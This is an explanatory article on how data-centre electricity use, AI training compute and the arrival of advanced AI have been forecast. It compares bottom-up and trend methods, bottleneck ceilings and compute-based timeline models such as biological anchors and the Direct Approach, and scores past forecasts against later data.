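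Traffic is also a poor guide to how much electricity networks use. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton explains that a network device's power draw depends on the number and speed of its ports, so it does not rise in proportion to the data passing through. When people began working from home during the coronavirus pandemic, traffic on Telefónica's telecoms networks jumped without a matching rise in energy use.

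Small differences in the assumed annual efficiency gain lead to large differences in forecast electricity use over 20 years. If Andrae and Edler had kept the gain at 10% a year throughout their expected scenario, the result for 2030 would have been about 1,820 TWh instead of 2,967. At 20% a year it would have been about 170 TWh, less than in 2010. They calculated that electricity per unit of data-centre traffic would have to fall 17-fold between 2015 and 2030, or about 17% a year, to keep total use flat. They expected only a fourfold fall, but electricity per unit of traffic was already falling faster than the 17% a year they thought unachievable.

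Andrae has since lowered his predictions, as Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported, although other people still quote the old ones.

### The growth that equipment counts missed

Forecasters who had counted equipment correctly still underestimated how much data-centre electricity use would grow. In 2016, Berkeley researchers expected US use to grow by 4% between 2014 and 2020, but their successors estimated that it had already grown by about 31% by 2018. Masanet and colleagues projected that worldwide use would reach 209.6 TWh in 2023, less than 5 TWh above its 2018 level, but US use alone rose by 100 TWh over those five years.

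The projections assumed that existing trends in equipment would continue. Koomey wrote that efficiency improvements could offset the next doubling of computing output after 2018 if companies and governments kept pursuing them. Output had been doubling about every three years, so the claim covered the period to about 2021. Masanet and Lei warned in March 2020 that AI could begin to outpace efficiency gains, but they gave no figure.

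Electricity use departed from the earlier pattern because companies bought large numbers of AI servers, each of which draws far more power than an ordinary server. According to Data Center Dynamics, US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018, as companies began using AI servers on a significant scale. By 2023 the total was 176 TWh.

The Berkeley researchers published these figures only in December 2024, in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), eight years after their previous report. Equipment counts appear rarely because they take a lot of data and work, and this one explained the upturn well after it had begun. A forecaster extending the trend would not have spotted the upturn sooner, because the series for total electricity use comes largely from the same counts.

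Once the growth was visible, the two methods gave similar answers. Berkeley Lab (2025) summarised the 2024 forecast as 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Extending the 2018–2023 growth rate for another five years gives 408 TWh, well inside that range, while extending the average rate since 2014 gives 326 TWh, at the bottom of it. A forecaster who knows that AI servers caused the acceleration has a reason to prefer starting from 2018.

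### Newer forecasts and their disagreements

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of Berkeley's earlier forecast. Their main forecast is 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of Berkeley's range, and 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

Global forecasts have changed less. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and forecast that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) gives 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030. Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% in data centres that focus on AI. In November 2026 the agency forecast roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under current and announced policies, according to Euronews'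 *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

That is not far below Andrae and Edler's best scenario for 2030, but the similarity is little evidence that their method was sound. They projected steady growth driven by traffic, whereas use stayed flat for years and then rose because of a type of server that their formula did not include.

The US and world forecasts are hard to reconcile. In 2024 the US accounted for about 46% of the world's data-centre electricity use. If Berkeley's forecast of 649 TWh for the US and the IEA's forecast of 1,000 TWh for the world are both right, the US share will be 65% in 2030. US use would more than triple in six years, while use in the rest of the world would grow by less than 60%. If the US share instead stayed at 46%, Berkeley's forecast would imply a world total of about 1,400 TWh.

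The IEA's 2025 forecast for the US was only about 430 TWh, which is outside Berkeley's range even though the two organisations use similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to how sensitive the forecasts are to assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* also identifies near-term server shipments as a key input to the IEA's forecast. A 2026 forecast for the US from the Electric Power Research Institute ranges from roughly 390 to 800 TWh in 2030.

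### Which inputs drive the range

Smith and colleagues changed one or two inputs at a time to see how much each affected their 2030 forecast:

| Change from the main forecast | US use in 2030, TWh | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 | +2.4% |
| AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| Servers running trained models are busier and draw more when idle | 782 | +20.6% |
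| All low values together | 521 | −19.6% |
| All high values together | 843 | +29.9% |

The largest effect comes from how servers behave when they run trained models for users, which is called inference. Their average power is

average power = full-load power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation),

where utilisation is the average share of a server's computing capacity in use. Operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, so many do little work the rest of the time. Suppose a server has a maximum rated power of 10 kilowatts and draws 7.5 kilowatts at full load. With utilisation of 20% and idle power at 20% of the rated maximum, it draws 3.1 kilowatts on average, and more than half of that comes from idling. Raising both percentages to 30% increases the average to 4.35 kilowatts, or 40% more electricity from the same server.

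Nobody has good measurements of utilisation or idle power. Berkeley researchers assumed 40% utilisation for inference in 2024, then cut their assumption to 20% for 2030 after talking to industry experts. Some experts said idle power might reach half of the rated maximum, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported the original idle-power figure of 20%.

The two extreme totals in the table assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. Smith and colleagues describe them as a stress test and do not assume that the inputs are correlated. If the four single changes are equally likely and independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a narrower range of about −14% to +21%, or 560 to 780 TWh.

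Even so, the real uncertainty is probably wider than the scenarios' range. Smith and colleagues varied chip shipments by 15%, but the market analysts who supply their data had recently cut forecasts of 2030 AI-chip shipments by as much as half. The scenarios also leave out technical breakthroughs and shortages of grid power. The IEA now expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, and thinks such bottlenecks make the highest near-term forecasts less likely.

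Berkeley's forecast for 2028 barely changed despite the cut in expected shipments because other revisions raised it. Chip companies were selling fewer but larger chips, each of which uses more power. The supply of silicon limits production, so putting more silicon into each chip means making fewer chips. An analyst who overestimates the number of chips is therefore likely to underestimate each chip's power use, and the errors partly cancel. To avoid depending on the number of chips, the analysts now use the amount of silicon to express future production in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip.

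A forecast of data-centre electricity use based on the number of AI queries would be unstable, because it would require predicting both how people's use of AI will change and how efficient AI will become. The IEA reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but tasks such as making videos or running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year in total.

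### How good the data are

Mytton and Ashtine traced the sources behind 258 estimates of data-centre electricity use in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021. Estimates for the same year often differed by a factor of ten. Only 31% of the 676 source links they examined led to peer-reviewed work. Another 11% had broken web links, and 10% gave too little detail for a reader to find the source.

Many of the publications also shared data sources. Mytton and Ashtine found that 43% cited the market-research firm IDC and 30% cited the network-equipment company Cisco. Some cited other studies based on IDC data. If IDC overestimates shipments, all of those studies can make the same mistake, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Extrapolations can also inherit assumptions from earlier ones. Andrae and Edler adapted the 2013 scenarios by Corcoran and Andrae, and the French think tank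 The Shift Project used Andrae and Edler's method in 2019. Mytton and Ashtine criticise the 5% limit on efficiency gains from 2022 onwards, which Andrae and Edler took from magazine articles without explaining the number.

Metered electricity use would be a better check. Ireland's statistics office publishes metered data-centre use, which rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. Meter readings show whether a count of equipment gives the right total, but not which part of the count is wrong if it doesn't.

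The shipment data limit how far ahead a count is useful. In a 2025 presentation on the Berkeley report, Smith said that forecasts three to four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but longer ones are much more speculative. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. For 2030, Smith and colleagues extended growth rates from a server forecast that ended in 2029, so their count of parts also includes an extrapolation.

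Bottom-up counting improves a forecast when a ratio between the components is changing and someone is measuring it. Between 2010 and 2018 the important ratio was servers per workload, and shipment data and workload estimates showed it falling. For AI servers, average power as a share of rated power matters at least as much as the number of machines, but operators have published very little data on that share.

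## Forecasts of AI computing power

Electricity use by the world's data centres stayed flat for years and then jumped. The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown more steadily, so it is easier to extrapolate. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* measured this growth in several ways and recommended assuming that compute grows four- to fivefold a year, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

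### Measuring the trend

The researchers fitted a straight line to the log of training compute by release date. To see how uncertain the slope was, they drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models and fitted the line again to each one. The answer depends on which models are on the list and when it starts:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
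| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5–11.8 |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | From 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | From 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |

Notable models have more than 1,000 citations, a record on a well-known benchmark, historical importance or many users. The "ten largest" are models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out.

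After five years, growth of 5.3 times a year produces 11 times as much compute as growth of 3.3 times a year. The lower figure comes from including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. They were so large for their time that they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. The figure of 9.5 for language models is high because these models started small and were catching up with the largest models of other kinds. They caught up around the launch of GPT-3 in 2020, and growth in the largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year.

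Forecasts also depend on the shape of the fitted line. For the ten largest models without AlphaGo, a line that bends in 2018 and a line that jumps in 2018 fit about equally well, and both fit much better than a single straight line. Recent growth is 4.2 times a year under the first and 4.8 under the second, so their forecasts differ by a factor of two after five years. The slowdown may have occurred because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, while growing past about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

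Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted the largest models of 2023. GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December, when Google released Gemini Ultra. The estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. However, the data behind those growth rates include the models being predicted. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have measured growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the ten largest. Those rates give 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ for March 2023, an almost ninefold range that includes the GPT-4 estimate.

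Models released after May 2024 are a fairer test of the forecast. Growth of four to five times a year from Gemini Ultra would put training compute at 4–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. By July 2026, the same growth would give about 2–3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known training run, for GPT-6 Astra, used nearly 10²⁷, which is between a third and just over half of the forecast.

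The published trend in AI compute has hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts growth in compute for notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010. In November 2026, Epoch AI still measured fivefold annual growth since 2020 for leading language models, a total rise of about 10,000-fold among the top five. But a slowdown would take time to appear in the fitted rate, because one model that falls short barely moves a line fitted to six years of data.

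Many of the data points are also guesses. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, notes that the statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 but probably not the largest. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and has now halved the estimate of the hardware behind them. If outside estimates of other companies' models are equally far off, errors of a factor of two or three in individual data points are normal.

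### Rebuilding the trend from spending

On the demand side, compute is spending times price-performance. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They used amortised costs, which include only the part of the hardware's value that one run uses up. The table puts this estimate between the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade and the earlier check on Epoch AI's newest figures. The second row borrows its price-performance figure from the first:

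| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Product | Measured growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decade | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | about 4 |
| Since 2016 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 (since 2018) |
| Since 2020 | 3.5 | 1.49 (since 2023) | 5.2 | 5 |

The products match the measured totals to within the uncertainty of the spending figures alone. They leave out one factor, utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that utilisation has risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Including it would raise the products from 3.6 to 4.0 and from 5.2 to 5.7.

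Price-performance has not grown steadily. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. A forecast that extrapolated the flat period would have missed this rise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) implies slower growth over a longer period. The performance of the leading AI clusters doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year. Using that rate for the period since 2020 lowers the product from 5.2 to 4.4, which is still within Epoch AI's range of four to six.

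### Rebuilding the trend from chips

From the supply side, the formula is

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration.

For example, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, a common level for training, the cluster would need about 92 days to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

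Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, except the one for utilisation, which is a 90% interval.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Duration | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Utilisation (22 models only) | 1.1 | 1.0–1.2 |
| **Training compute, measured directly** | **4.17** | **3.74–4.62** |

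The yearly growth rates of chip speed, chip numbers and duration multiply to 3.65, and including utilisation raises the product to 4.0. This is below 4.17 because some developers publish the number of chips but not the duration, and others do the reverse, so each rate is estimated from a different set of models. If every model had a figure for every factor, the slopes of least-squares lines fitted to the logs of the factors would add up exactly to the slope for their product. When Epoch AI used only models with figures for chip speed, chip numbers and duration, and fitted a line to the product of the three, it got growth of 4.27 times a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

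This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers often estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For those models, both sides of the comparison use the same data. The cluster figures are a more independent check. Chip speed multiplied by the number of chips grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, close to the factor of 2.5 for the performance of the leading clusters.

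Training compute grew much faster than the leading clusters did, and longer training runs made up most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If nothing replaced this source of growth once runs reach the nine-month limit, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4's compute at fivefold a year to mid-2027 and 3.6-fold a year after that gives about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030, compared with 1.6 × 10³⁰ if fivefold growth continued. If the hardware used for the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year after mid-2027, as the leading clusters did, the result would be 2 × 10²⁹.

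Developers can avoid the slowdown by using more chips per run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters. A run can therefore use more chips than one data centre holds, but no more than the company owns or can rent.

### When the lowest ceiling decides

Bottlenecks combine differently from factors. A run needs enough electricity, chips and data at the same time, and having twice as much data as it needs doesn't make up for having half the electricity. The largest run is therefore a minimum:

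largest run = min(trend, electricity ceiling, chip ceiling, data ceiling, latency ceiling).

Latency here means the delays in the computation that adding more chips cannot remove. Raising any ceiling except the lowest does not change the result.

When the ceilings are uncertain, the lowest one tends to fall below all of their central estimates. If four ceilings each have a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and a standard error of 0.5 in log10, and their errors are independent, at least one will probably turn out low, and the median of the minimum is about 3 × 10²⁹. With perfectly correlated errors, it is 10³⁰. A forecaster who compares only the central estimates will overestimate the largest run unless the errors are almost perfectly correlated.

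Dependence between constraints matters just as much for probabilities. If each of four constraints has an 80% chance of permitting the trend, and they are independent, the chance that all four permit it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they always permit or block it together, the chance is 80%. If the ceilings they set are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is about 56%. In the worst case, where no two constraints block the trend together, it is 20%.

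Money is the most obvious factor that affects several constraints on AI at once. High revenue would pay for power plants, chip factories and new training data, while a slump would reduce spending on all three. But some shocks affect only one constraint. For example, a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips but not of American electricity.

### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

In an August 2024 study of four constraints on AI scaling, Epoch AI extrapolated the fourfold annual growth in training compute. It noted that this growth was unusually fast compared with the peak rates for mobile phone adoption (twofold a year), solar installation (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Continuing the trend would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The Decoder compared this increase to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

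The table shows the study's range for each ceiling and adds a midpoint (the geometric mean of the range's two ends) and a probability. The probabilities were calculated by treating each range as an 80% interval of a lognormal distribution, and are not Epoch AI's.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | Midpoint | Chance of permitting 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
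| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 80% |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ | 82% |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ | over 99% |

Of the four constraints, electricity has the range with the lowest midpoint, which equals the size of the training run that Epoch AI judged feasible. If the constraints are independent, the chance that all four permit such a run is only 33%, and the median for the largest possible run is about 10²⁹ FLOP. If they move together, the chance is 50%. These figures are rough, because a company willing to pay more could probably raise the electricity ceiling. Even so, whether the run is "likely feasible" depends on how the constraints are assumed to be related, as well as on their ranges.

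A list of limits can also be incomplete. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that the time chips need to exchange data would start to limit runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size the earlier study had judged feasible. This limit is softer than the others. Chips wait longer as runs grow, but a developer could raise the limit by processing more data between model updates. The paper put the hard limit from latency at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

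### How the build-out compares

Companies have since built and planned enough hardware that the physical limits look higher. An H100 that sustains 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for nine months performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 17 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. The run would need between four and five data centres of Hyperion's planned size. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so they could start some of them in 2028 and still finish by 2030.

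The same check applies to electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that efficiency, 17 million H100 equivalents would need 27 gigawatts. But the power demand of the leading clusters doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, so performance per watt grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year. Four more years at that rate would reduce the requirement to about 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If it succeeds, one company will have enough power for the run well before 2030, although that power will be spread over many sites and shared with its customers.

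This suggests that the 2024 study's middle estimate for electricity was too low, or at least that electricity is no longer clearly the tightest limit. However, in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow AI progress before 2030, despite hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment.

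So far, physical limits have not determined the size of the largest training run. In 2026, the tightest limit seems to have been what a company was willing to spend on one model. In December 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, which could have trained GPT-6 Astra (10²⁷ operations) in about two weeks. The company used most of its capacity for other things, which would include experiments and serving its customers. Colossus 2 could perform more than 10²⁸ operations in six months, over ten times the largest known run.

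That ceiling is also the hardest to extend to 2030. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and two weeks of that budget is about $2 billion. If the cost of the largest run grew from $2 billion at the past rate of 3.5 times a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $300 billion, six times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would cost somewhat less, because training compute would have to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year from GPT-6 Astra.

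Total supply also sets a limit, because the leading developers can't keep taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity forever. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making the total grow faster would require dramatic economic changes. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The rates above lead to a similar figure. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only with price-performance, at 1.49 times a year, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude, a quarter of the present 0.70.

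### Scoring AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it by 1.5 times a year. Together, these rates imply that the leading company's compute would grow by 3.4 times a year, or about 40-fold over the three years to December 2027.

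AI 2027 based its forecast for the world's stock of AI computing power partly on growth in chip production, which is limited by the slowest-growing input. Making AI chips takes silicon wafers, fast memory and packaging. AI 2027 projected that two of these inputs would grow by 1.6 times a year. Total production of the third would grow by only 1.1 times a year, but the share going to AI would grow by 1.5 times. Chip production could therefore grow by about 1.6 times a year, and improvements in the chips themselves would account for the remaining factor of 1.4 in the stock's growth.

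Enough time has passed to score some of this:

- **World supply grew faster than forecast.** Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts recent growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times a year. The seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured earlier equals 3.3. Over three years, the forecast rate gives an 11-fold rise, while these two give 18-fold and 36-fold.
- **The leading company's growth is roughly on course, if OpenAI carries out its plans.** Going from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to between 10 and 15 in 2027 means growth of 2.3 to 2.8 times a year. With performance per watt improving by 1.33 times a year, compute would grow by 3.1 to 3.7 times a year.
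- **Training runs are behind.** The scenario has AIs trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027, or about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times GPT-4's compute, and fivefold annual growth from there would not reach 1,000 until 2028.

The training forecast could still come true. Colossus 2 could perform 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about ten months if SpaceXAI used the whole site for one run, but the run would have to start by about February 2027. Anthropic has delayed its next large run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use far fewer operations, 1.5 × 10²⁷.

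The forecasts underestimated growth in the world's supply of chips but overestimated the size of training runs. A forecaster who had known the true growth in supply would have predicted even larger training runs and missed by more. Forecasters also needed to know how much of its capacity a company would give to one model.

Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which is a few weeks from now. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Anthropic's disclosure makes the projected total less likely, because several models that seemed certain to exceed that threshold probably don't.

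### Whether one measure of compute is enough

New chip designs are making a FLOP less comparable from one chip to another, but all these forecasts treat it as the same on every chip. Some chips hold their memory beside the processor, which moves data faster without raising the peak number of operations per second. Others perform a more complex calculation that is counted as one operation. Peak speed was already a loose guide to actual speed, since well-tuned software reaches 35–50% of it and other software as little as 10–20%. On this view, forecasters should model each type of chip separately, with its own bottlenecks, instead of extending a single trend line.

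Number formats cause a similar problem on ordinary chips. Most chips perform operations on 8-bit numbers twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, but with less precision. Nvidia's Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov's comment in backslashN's thread. The same training run on the same hardware could then have a FLOP count 4.4 times as high, depending on the format.

Moving entirely from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would raise training compute only once, by a factor of 4.4, which equals about 11 months of growth at the current trend. The long-run growth rate would stay the same. Training compute also counts the operations a run performs, so a gap between peak and actual chip speed affects the supply-side estimate but not the total itself. The trend for notable models has stayed between 4.1 and 4.4 times a year in measurements from 2010 onwards, even as developers moved from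 a few graphics cards to dedicated clusters and changed number formats. That record is a good reason to keep using the single trend for the next two years or so, while chips of the current kind will probably still do most of the training. It is a weaker reason to trust the trend to 2030, when spending and supply would have to reach unprecedented levels.

FLOP/s already understates growth in inference capacity. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips improved more than their peak speeds indicate. If those rates held for two years, a forecast based on FLOP/s would understate the capacity to run agents by a factor of about three.

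## Dating advanced AI from the compute it would need

A forecast of training compute can also give a date for advanced AI, provided the forecaster can estimate how much compute such an AI would take to train. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a capability, such as doing all cognitive work as well as a human professional, and estimate the compute needed to train an AI that has it with the algorithms of a base year. This is the requirement, *T*.
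2. Project how much a developer will spend on the largest training run each year.
3. Multiply by price-performance to get physical compute.
4. Multiply by algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year to get effective compute.
5. Read off the first year in which effective compute exceeds *T*.

If effective compute starts at *C* and grows by a constant factor *g* each year, it reaches a threshold *T* in (log *T* − log *C*) ÷ log *g* years. Real forecasts usually cap spending, which complicates the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", is the best-known example, and *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises its inputs. Here is a simplified version with similar numbers.

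If *T* is 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a $1 million run in 2020 supplies 10²³ FLOP, effective compute has to rise by 12 orders of magnitude to reach *T*.

- Spending can grow to 1% of US GDP, about $210 billion in 2020, which supplies 5.3 of the 12. GDP growth of 3% a year raises that ceiling by 0.013 orders of magnitude a year.
- Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, adding 0.12 a year.
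- The compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, adding another 0.12.

If spending reaches its ceiling in time, the other 6.7 orders of magnitude accumulate at 0.25 a year, which takes 26 years and gives a date of 2046. If algorithmic efficiency instead triples every year, those 6.7 orders accumulate at 0.61 a year and the date is 2031. The 2031 date also requires spending to triple every year and total algorithmic progress slightly above five orders of magnitude, Cotra's highest limit. A tenfold increase in *T* delays the date by about four years in the slow case and 1.6 years in the fast one.

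### Four versions of the method

Cotra based her compute requirement on biological anchors. For several of them, she started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network to match it. That amount depends on the length of the tasks the AI has to learn, so she made separate estimates for task lengths ranging from seconds to years. Another anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for *T*. She assumed that spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency would each follow an S-curve and eventually level off.

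Epoch AI published its Direct Approach in 2023. It replaces biology with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens (pieces of words) *D* in its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β.

*E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remaining error, *L* − *E*, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a human's. As this error shrinks, the judge needs a longer text to tell them apart. Epoch AI's sign of a transformative AI, one whose effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, was the ability to write scientific papers that human judges cannot distinguish from an expert's.

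A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI guessed that human judges need around 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge to tell a model's text from a human's, so for a human judge to need the whole paper, an ideal judge must need about 105 tokens. If the judge wants odds of ten to one, *L* − *E* has to be ln 10 ÷ 105, or 0.022. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, and the usual rule that training takes 6*ND* operations, the smallest training run that achieves this needs about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But lowering β from 0.28 to 0.23, one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model, raises this to 5 × 10³³ FLOP.

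Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text. It therefore reduced the result's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a log scale to five-sevenths of its original size, which lowers 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁸. Its program then repeatedly drew random values for every input. The probability for each year is the share of draws in which effective compute exceeds *T*.

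Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) modeled growth in the inputs differently. In his model, research spending determines how fast hardware and algorithms improve, and AI speeds up the research by automating part of it. Davidson put the median compute requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. By the time AI could do 20%, he expected it to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, automation cut the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

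Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the feedback to the whole economy. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The model calculates how a planner would invest to maximise people's consumption over time, given added costs for expanding production quickly. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. An optional version makes the planner uncertain, which would tend to lower investment and slow automation.

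| Model | Requirement | How inputs grow | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Weighted biological anchors, around 10³⁵ FLOP | Separate S-curves | About 2050 |
| Direct Approach | Scaling law and length of a scientific paper | Past trends with ceilings | 2036, later 2029 |
| Davidson | Cotra's method, median 10³⁶ FLOP | Research spending, sped up by AI | 2043 |
| GATE | Cotra's method, adjustable by the user | Investment from a growing economy | Depends on the scenario |

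The medians are for slightly different events, because Davidson's AI has to do all cognitive tasks while Epoch AI's has to transform the economy. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which accompanies a newer model of AI research, Davidson and GATE both set *T* the same way Cotra did, so three of the four requirements rely on her method. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the method is right.

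### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compared the forecasts with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's figures. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts fell short mostly because they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated that it tripled each year. Their other assumptions implied that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the data, so algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a log scale. Their forecasts of spending and price-performance were fairly close, but they ignored the lengthening of training runs.

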